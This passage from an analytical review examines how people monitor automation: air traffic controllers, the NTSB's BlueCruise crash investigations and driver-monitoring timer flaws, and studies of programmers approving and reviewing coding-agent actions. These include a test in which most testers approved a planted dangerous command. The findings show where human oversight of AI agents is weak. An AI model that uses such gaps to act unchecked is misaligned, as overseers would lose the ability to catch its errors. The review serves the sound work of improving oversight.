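The controllers looked at the camera view least when they had both jobs. Its share of fixations fell from 62% with ground traffic alone to 24%, while the flight strips' share rose from 16% to 52%. Li and colleagues interpret this as controllers adapting their strategy and using the strips to prepare. That is plausible, since the strips cover every flight at both airports and also help controllers remember what they have postponed. But the strips show only what a controller or the system has entered, so a controller looking at them could miss a vehicle that strays onto the runway and is visible only in the camera view.

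Li and colleagues conclude that one controller can manage both airports without compromising safety. The eye-tracking results don't establish this, because the study didn't compare them with results from controllers in an ordinary tower. The researchers chose the 60-second samples to capture the most critical moments, so the table doesn't describe a whole shift or the quiet periods when vigilance is hardest to maintain. The sample size of 32 refers to exercises, not people, so one controller's habits could affect several results.

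In two of the trial's exercises, a controller selected the wrong radio frequency, then noticed and corrected the mistake. The controllers also advised leaving extra time and space between take-offs, so that they could watch one aircraft leave the ground before clearing the next at the other airport. That would ease the demand on their attention but reduce the amount of traffic a single controller could handle.

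## Crash investigations and driver monitoring systems

A naturalistic study can record many hours of driving without a serious crash, whereas crash investigators start from a crash and work backwards, using whatever the vehicle recorded. If there is video of the cabin, they can label where the driver looked. Otherwise they depend on the car's estimate of the driver's gaze, its log of warnings, and its data on speed, braking and steering. Once they have matched the clocks of these records, they can put the driver's glances, the warnings and the impact on one timeline.

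The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) does this for two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. Three people died. The cars kept no video of their drivers, and some of the other records were missing:

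| Record | What it holds | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, braking and steering | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze, five times a second, and one photo of the driver | Last 5 s | Last 5 s |
| BlueCruise module | What the car detected ahead | Nothing | Last 2 s |
| Data sent to Ford about warnings | Time of each warning | Until 6 s before impact | Until 23 s before impact |
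| Data sent to Ford about driving mode | Speed and mode, once a second | Until 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from that trip |

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving from San Antonio towards Houston with BlueCruise on, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed of 75 mph. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it.

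| Seconds before impact | Warning or gaze |
|---|---|
| 29 | Chime and visual warning, after at least 5 s of looking away |
| 8 | The same warning, again after at least 5 s of looking away |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

The driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen. The car sampled his gaze every 0.2 seconds, so his final look at the road appears in the data as a single sample.

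The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, by adding these four seconds to the two longer looks away that set off the warnings. But the first of those looks began at least 34 seconds before impact, so the total covers a period slightly longer than 30 seconds. It is also a minimum, because it leaves out any shorter looks away between the warnings.

Drivers are more likely to notice a stopped car in a 0.4-second look if they expect one. In one experiment that the NTSB cites, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people judged the scenes with 80% accuracy after seeing less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on a nearly empty motorway at night is much closer to the second experiment.

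The driver's own account would have been a poor guide to his attention, and the car's only photo could also mislead. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", though he said he might have glanced at the screen. The photo, taken two seconds before impact, shows him upright and facing forward, with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, but the gaze log recorded him looking at the screen at that moment.

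The driver was also the only reliable safeguard against this hazard. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle it has never detected moving. Ford chose this design because road signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and braking for them would be dangerous. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on, but it didn't activate.

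The NTSB attributes the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation and complacency. The gaze log is better evidence for this than the crash, because he would have watched the road just as little if the lane had been clear. The log can't show what he would have done without BlueCruise, since people also look at maps when they steer themselves. The naturalistic studies of Tesla drivers make it plausible that he would have taken shorter glances away from the road.

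### How a driver monitoring system decides when to warn

Older driver monitoring systems relied only on steering wheel sensors, which can't detect where the driver is looking. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated involved a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

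A camera on top of the Mach-E's steering column points at the driver's face. Its software estimates gaze direction from the eyes and head, then assigns the gaze to a zone, much as a researcher assigns a fixation to an area of interest. The zones include the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments, the side windows and the footwells. Only gaze assigned to the windscreen counts as looking at the road.

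A timer runs for as long as the gaze stays in the other zones. The warnings then come in this order:

1. After 5 seconds, a visual warning appears among the instruments and a chime sounds. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
3. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

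The NTSB found a flaw in how the timer resets. A look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds normally sets it back to zero. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5, or 96% of the time, without getting a warning. In San Antonio, the software rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, sets a limit on the total time a driver looks away from the road as well as on each single look. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The total resets only after the driver has watched the road for 2 seconds.

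In this invented example, a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second:

| Time (s) | Looking at | Reset timer at the end (s) | Cumulative total at the end (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | Screen | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | Road | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 to 5.5 | Screen | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5.5 to 6.0 | Road | 0 | 5.0 |
| 6.0 to 8.5 | Screen | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8.5 to 9.0 | Road | 0 | 7.5 |
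| 9.0 to 11.5 | Screen | 2.5 | 10.0 (warning) |

The reset timer never gets past 2.5 seconds, so the driver could continue like this for an hour without a warning from Ford's system. Euro NCAP's 3-second limit for a single look would not have caught the pattern either. The cumulative measure flags it after 11.5 seconds.

A cumulative measure also has drawbacks. If the software counts glances at mirrors and side windows as looking off the road, it will warn a careful driver who checks them often in heavy traffic. Those warnings may also draw the driver's eyes off the road, as Autopilot's reminders did.

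It is less clear that a cumulative measure would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver got a warning 8 seconds before impact, and 3 seconds later he was looking at the screen again. A cumulative warning after that would have been his third in about half a minute, and it might have come too late. Keeping the second warning on until he had watched the road for 2 seconds might have helped more, by giving him longer to realise that the Honda wasn't moving. But drivers can learn to do whatever silences a reminder, as the new Tesla users did.

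### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph, killing both other drivers. One was standing beside the cars and the other was apparently getting out.

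The car warned the Ford driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. Its log shows her looking at the windscreen continuously for the last five seconds, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the photo from two seconds before impact suggests she was not attentive. She faces forward with both eyes open, and her left hand holds a dark object with a straight edge, which the investigators think was a phone resting on top of the steering wheel.

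The camera sits below the top of the wheel and faces the driver, so it can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but not whether she is looking at the road or at something in front of it. A phone held at the top of the wheel is in nearly the same direction as the road.

The investigators tested this in a stationary Mach-E, with a man seated as the driver had been. When he looked at a phone held above the wheel, either upright or sideways, the software classified his gaze as in the windscreen zone. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the software correctly classified his gaze as in the instrument zone. The phone presumably raised his gaze just enough to cross the boundary between the zones.

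The test shows the car would have missed a driver using a phone in this way, but it doesn't show whether she was using one. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity. The NTSB calls phone use "likely" and suggests she held the phone there to avoid warnings, though her motive is harder to establish from a single photo.

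She had also been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of her blood serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2, because serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, and added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash. It estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she hit the Elantra, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08. Later tests also found cannabis, but its effect is uncertain because the laboratory report doesn't give the time of the sample. The monitoring system is designed to detect only distraction, not impairment.

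Alcohol makes the gaze log even harder to interpret, because an impaired driver could look at a stopped car and still respond too late. The NTSB lists alcohol, disengagement and speed as factors that may have interacted, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

The effect of speed is easier to calculate. The limit in the roadworks was 45 mph, and the shape of the road let drivers see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. Covering that distance took about 5 seconds at her actual speed and would have taken nearly 8 at the limit. She had less time than that to see the stopped vehicles, because a car ahead of her swerved around them and must have hidden them for part of the approach. The BlueCruise module recorded only the two seconds before impact, so the investigators couldn't tell how much less.

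Ford offered cruise control that follows the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with that feature on, they could set the car to travel as much as 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB concludes that if the car had been traveling at 45 mph, the collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

### Ford's response and the European rule

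Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA, and that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". But Ford had designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds, so its statement doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, which is about the design.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time its warnings to keep looks away short. These recommendations cover new vehicles, so cars already sold could keep the existing timer unless Ford changes their software too. The NTSB also considers a camera combined with a steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone, and it approves of limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways.

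The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, can order recalls. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation in January 2025. The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring systems. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that meet much the same criteria that the NTSB recommended to Ford.

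The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The rule covers manual driving as well as partial automation. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver whose gaze stays for 3.5 seconds in an area the rule defines as distracting. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds.

At motorway speeds, this is 1.5 seconds sooner than Ford's first warning. A car at 75 mph covers about 50 metres in that time. But these limits apply only to one continuous look. None of the San Antonio driver's recorded looks at the screen in the last five seconds lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so a system that applied only this limit would probably not have given a warning either. Euro NCAP's cumulative measure also counts repeated looks, but it is required only for a good rating, not by law.

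### A paid operator in Tempe

Unlike drivers who buy a car with partial automation, the operator of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, was employed to watch the road and the automated system and to take over if necessary. She was alone in the car on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

This car did have a camera filming the operator, and the NTSB found from the footage that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television programme. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The car covered about 90 metres in between, at roughly 40 mph. Its sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

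The total time an operator spends looking down is more informative than the last glance before a crash. A single badly timed glance may be bad luck, but an operator who looks down for a third of the trip is taking the same risk repeatedly. Uber could have discovered this behavior from its own recordings, but its managers rarely reviewed them. The company had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

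The operator looked away from the road even though she was paid to watch it and a camera was filming her. Nobody was using the camera to correct her while she drove. A driver monitoring system like Ford's would probably have warned her during her last look away from the road, which lasted about five seconds, but only just before she looked up anyway.

### A record made up of failures

In each of its earlier investigations of partial automation, the NTSB also found that inattention or distraction was part of the probable cause. One driver, in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone. Investigators would see this pattern even if most drivers who use partial automation watched the road carefully, because attentive drivers avoid many of the crashes that would be investigated. The driver who steered around the Honda in San Antonio appears in the record only because the car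 behind her hit it.

Crash reports alone can't show how dangerous it is to look away from the road, because they don't show how often drivers look away without crashing. Suppose drivers were looking away in 80% of a set of crashes. If they look away 20% of the time in ordinary driving, a crash is 16 times as likely in a second of looking away as in a second of watching the road. If they look away 80% of the time in ordinary driving, the same crash reports show no extra risk.

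Even the number of failures is uncertain. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from this data. Ford's data programmes didn't transmit whether the airbags had deployed. The difference between the companies' counts is therefore weak evidence of whose drivers pay more attention. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturers of crashes.

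Comparing whole fleets of cars avoids some of these problems. An IIHS study that the NTSB cites compared Nissan and BMW vehicles with partial automation against the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation was not associated with a lower crash rate. Because the comparison doesn't include data on drivers' gaze, it can't show whether inattention cancelled out a benefit or there was little benefit to begin with. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, before hands-free systems such as BlueCruise became common.

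## Usage records of people supervising AI agents

A coding agent (a program that writes and runs software for a user) normally records only what its user types and clicks, whereas Ford's cars tracked their drivers' gaze. Most studies of people supervising AI agents therefore infer attention from approvals, interruptions and how long reviews take. Nearly all of these studies are about programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

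An agent's text and code stay on the screen, unlike a driver's view of the road, so the user can read them during the work, afterwards or not at all. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Users can also run several agents at once. If each agent works for ten minutes and its output takes five minutes to read, one person can supervise three agents (a fan-out of three) and spends all their time reading.

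The agent usually calls the user back, either to ask permission for an action or to hand over finished work. The user needs to check different things in each case, because reviewing the finished code may not reveal what the agent did along the way, such as reading a file of passwords.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent at any time. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026.

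| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

People may pay less attention as they get used to the agent, much as participants in the complacency experiments neglected reliable automation. Anthropic favors the explanation that users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt nearly twice as often as newer users, but more than nine in ten of their turns still run without an interruption.

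Experienced users' higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it looks, because users who approve actions by hand can also stop the agent by rejecting one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of permission requests. At that rate, a user who received five requests in a hypothetical turn would have a 14% chance of rejecting at least one. Adding a 5% chance of interrupting raises the chance of stopping the agent to about 18%, twice the experienced users' 9%. The real gap would be smaller because both groups mix manual and automatic approval, but experienced users could be stopping the agent less often overall.

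Several other differences could also explain the higher interruption rate:

- Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.
- Their turns may be longer. If they last 1.8 times as long, the number of interruptions per minute hasn't risen.
- They may have been unusual from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

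Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which suggests that they had followed at least some of the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that an agent is stuck without reading anything it wrote. Anthropic used its own model to classify these reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

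Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less attention, because even an attentive user would intervene less if less went wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

### Stepping in when something looks wrong

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't come from an agent's maker. It surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

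This partly supports Anthropic's reading, since many users say they watch whether the agent is doing what they asked. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer checks or more safeguards. These people tended to approve more actions without close review. The survey's sample wasn't representative, and its self-reports can't establish how closely anyone watched.

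Operators who step in when something looks wrong also depend on the fault being visible. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

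People who kept interacting with the agent did not always scrutinize its work. In the earlier interviews, people described long exchanges in which they answered only "yes" or "no", or told the agent to fix something. One said they didn't go through much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". Someone like this could interrupt often and still accept any defect that doesn't stop the program from running. A record of interruptions would make that person look more attentive than someone who read all the code without interrupting.

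### What an approval shows

Users can approve nearly every permission request and still read each one. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. So Anthropic may be right to suggest that users who approve 97% of requests are often clicking without reading, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

The company contrasts this with proposed plans, 39% of which users reject. But a task may have one plan and many permission requests. Someone who rejects 3% of requests has a 39% chance of rejecting at least one in a task with 16 of them. Users can also reject a plan to ask for a change, even when nothing in it is dangerous.

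A better test is to plant a request that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests. If testers rejected harmless requests at about the same rate, those who saw the command after 50 or more requests barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

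This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic randomized where the command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers were also working in a test environment instead of their own code, and some may have read the command and decided it couldn't do any harm there. Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, 13.6% is so low that these weaknesses would have to be large to make the approvals look careful.

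Programmers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with permission requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. The measure is also broad. The figures for single kinds of action were lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

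People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, either of which might affect both how many problems people hear about and how many actions they approve. Programmers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands. Warning people about risks may therefore help less than showing them something specific to check, although a survey can't establish that either makes people approve actions more carefully.

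*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on phone permissions and security warnings that even someone who reads a request may not understand it. An approval log doesn't show whether the user understood the command, misread it or never looked at it. It also omits the attention people give before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that programmers' oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the work. Someone who has spent ten minutes narrowing a task may have good reason to approve its routine steps quickly.

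### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually submit finished changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague can comment on it, approve it or ask for more work before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

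Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's monthly total of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. This table applies those percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests:

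| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

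A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without reading. The monthly figures are slightly more informative. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read as closely and found problems at the same rate, the number of reviews with comments should have increased too. Either they read less closely or they had less to comment on, perhaps because an automated reviewer had already raised the obvious problems.

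The outcomes don't show which it was. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, but a mistake leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo it. A steady rate could mean that reviewers were still attentive, that automated review caught what they missed, or that human review had never prevented many reverts.

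Review time is just as ambiguous, because it includes any hours when the pull request sat untouched. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closing than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. It seems that reviewers had to spread limited attention over far more code, whoever or whatever wrote it, and did not neglect AI-written code in particular.

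Other collections of pull requests point in different directions:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI and non-AI work. It reads this as a sign of reduced attention. But the figure would also fall if programmers submitted more lines for the same job and reviewers wrote as many comments as before.
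- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments, on average, than those written by people.

The last two are compatible if reviewers trust a colleague who submits AI-assisted code more than they trust an agent that opens its own pull request. Reviewers may also have commented more because the agents' code was worse or the task was harder, so even comment counts are an uncertain measure of attention.

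### Where programmers look

Eye tracking can show whether a programmer looked at the code at all. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short files that contained deliberate faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code couldn't explain any effect of the label.

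Participants spent longer fixating on passages with the AI label. The increase was as much as 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage, but negligible for very short ones. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants took more time without reading more thoroughly, although many had said they did.

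That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. When someone reads a passage twice, their eyes make jumps of the same length both times, yet most people would call the second reading extra care. Counting the faults that participants found could have helped settle this, but the study didn't measure fault detection. Some participants also looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, so part of the extra time may come from having a specification to check against rather than from distrust of AI.

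*GazeCopilot* (2025) summarises other gaze studies, which report that programmers pay less attention to AI suggestions and put off checking them. The difference may arise because Khojah's participants only had to review, whereas programmers who receive suggestions while writing code have other work to do. Competing tasks had a similar effect in the complacency experiments. Recordings of dedicated review sessions may therefore overstate how closely programmers read an agent's work on an ordinary day.

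Few researchers have recorded gaze during long agent runs. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked people's eyes while an agent worked on programming tasks, which is closer to this than most studies get. Khojah's sessions lasted an hour, while Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Code also scrolls, so software has to match each fixation to the line on screen at that moment.

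*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers at the programming-tools company JetBrains, that might make longer recordings practical. The prototype uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a programmer looks at and for how long, and a companion program records conversations with an AI assistant. A webcam will probably assign some looks to the wrong line, but it may be accurate enough to show whether someone looked at a permission request before approving it.

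## Why laboratory findings and operational findings differ

Programmers reviewing code in an experiment had no other work competing for their attention, unlike most people who use coding agents. This is one of several conditions that change between a laboratory and a workplace. Here are six of them for the 2018 Delft dial experiment, the simulator study of 747 pilots and the month-long study of borrowed Teslas:

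| | Dial task | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a critical event happens | About once a second | At least four planted faults in about an hour | Rarely, at a rate nobody sets or knows |
| Length of watch | 90 seconds at a time | One hour | A month of ordinary trips |
| Expertise | Students with 20 seconds of practice | Airline pilots | Drivers new to partial automation |
| What a miss can cost | Nothing | Some embarrassment | A life |
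| Freedom to do other things | None | Only the work of flying | Phone, food, passengers, switching the automation off |
| Knowing what to look for | Yes, a pointer crossing a line | No, the faults came without warning | Only roughly: any hazard, or any mistake by the car |

All six change together, so comparing the dial task with the road can't show which of them caused the findings to differ. Researchers have probably studied the rate of events the most.

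### Waiting for a failure

Suppose an automated system fails once in 1,000 hours, and an experimenter wants each participant to face 20 failures. The expected observation time is:

20 failures × 1,000 hours per failure = 20,000 hours

Each participant would need ten years to complete 20,000 hours, working 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. If failures happen at random, that period could contain as few as 12 or as many as 29, and the experimenter would need about 28,000 hours to be 95% sure of seeing at least 20 failures.

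Experiments therefore raise the failure rate. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation had the higher constant reliability faced 20 failures in 100 minutes, 12,000 times the rate in this example.

Sharing the failures among participants still leaves a long study and an imprecise estimate. If 24 people share the 20,000 hours, each has to watch for about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. If they catch 10 of the 20 failures between them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

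An experimenter can make the automation fail once for each participant, at the end of a session, so 20 participants provide 20 responses to an unexpected failure. But an operator who has seen an hour of faultless automation may not behave like one who has seen a thousand hours of it. The experimenter also can't repeat the test with the same people, because they now know that the system can fail.

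Large fleets accumulate hours quickly. If a system fails about once every 1,000 hours and 10,000 drivers each use it for an hour a day, it will fail about ten times a day across the fleet. Researchers then have to find those failures in the recordings and need to know where each driver was looking at the time.

Research on visual search suggests that how well people catch failures depends on how common the failures are, so raising the failure rate as a shortcut in the laboratory could distort the results.

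### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Adding other, more common targets didn't solve the problem.

As with Mackworth's observers, people may miss more targets because they have lost sensitivity or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′ and the evidence people want as the criterion, c. Both come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

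d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In a hypothetical example, a screener catches 90% of targets and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags, so d′ is about 2.6 and c is 0. When targets become rare, the screener catches 70% of them and wrongly stops 2% of harmless bags. The screener can still tell targets from harmless bags just as well (d′ is still about 2.6), but c has risen to 0.77.

The higher criterion can be reasonable. In 1,000 bags with 20 targets, the screener misses four more targets but stops about 78 fewer harmless bags. That is better overall unless missing a target is more than about 20 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, as it surely is if the target is a bomb.

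The experiments mostly fit this pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

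People also look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They therefore miss some targets because they stop searching before reaching them. An experiment with frequent targets will make people's searches look more thorough than they would be at work.

Searching an image differs from supervising an automated system, though. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the person moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments are brief. A closer comparison is the simulation of camera surveillance in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. Participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two threats in two hours,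 and 25% when there were 25 threats. Even the rarer threats came about once an hour, a thousand times as often as failures in the earlier example.

Laboratory experiments don't justify extending these curves down to one failure in 1,000 hours. Caruso and colleagues found that most experiments with rare targets put one in 2–5% of images, and few went below 1%. Grier (2003) gives the same range for signals in laboratory vigilance tasks, 2–5% of events. Studying lower rates takes enormous amounts of data. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes researchers who used about 200 million trials from a mobile game in which players act as airport screeners. They found that players were most likely to miss extremely rare items, although players of a phone game risk nothing by missing one.

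### Whether training, stakes and feedback change the effect

Trained people, like untrained people, are worse at finding targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this effect in 125 new screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they pooled. But the professionals in these studies were mostly taking a researcher's test, so the results are better evidence of the effect of expertise than of how well people do at work.

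Higher stakes seem to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, but not eliminate it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned larger rewards, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer hazards when the hazards were more dangerous, but they still missed a larger share when hazards were rare. Points and video clips are weak substitutes for the fear of a crash, so real stakes might help more.

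Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect of rarity. In many of them, people learn after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was present, which encourages people to expect none. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted considerably more in studies with this kind of feedback than in studies without any. They also cite a road-hazard experiment in which people missed hazards more often when they were rare, but only if they received feedback.

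Most operators get much less feedback than participants in laboratory experiments, because their lapses usually have no consequences. Applying the laboratory figures directly to driving is therefore unwise, even though the experiments were careful.

### Inserting false threats

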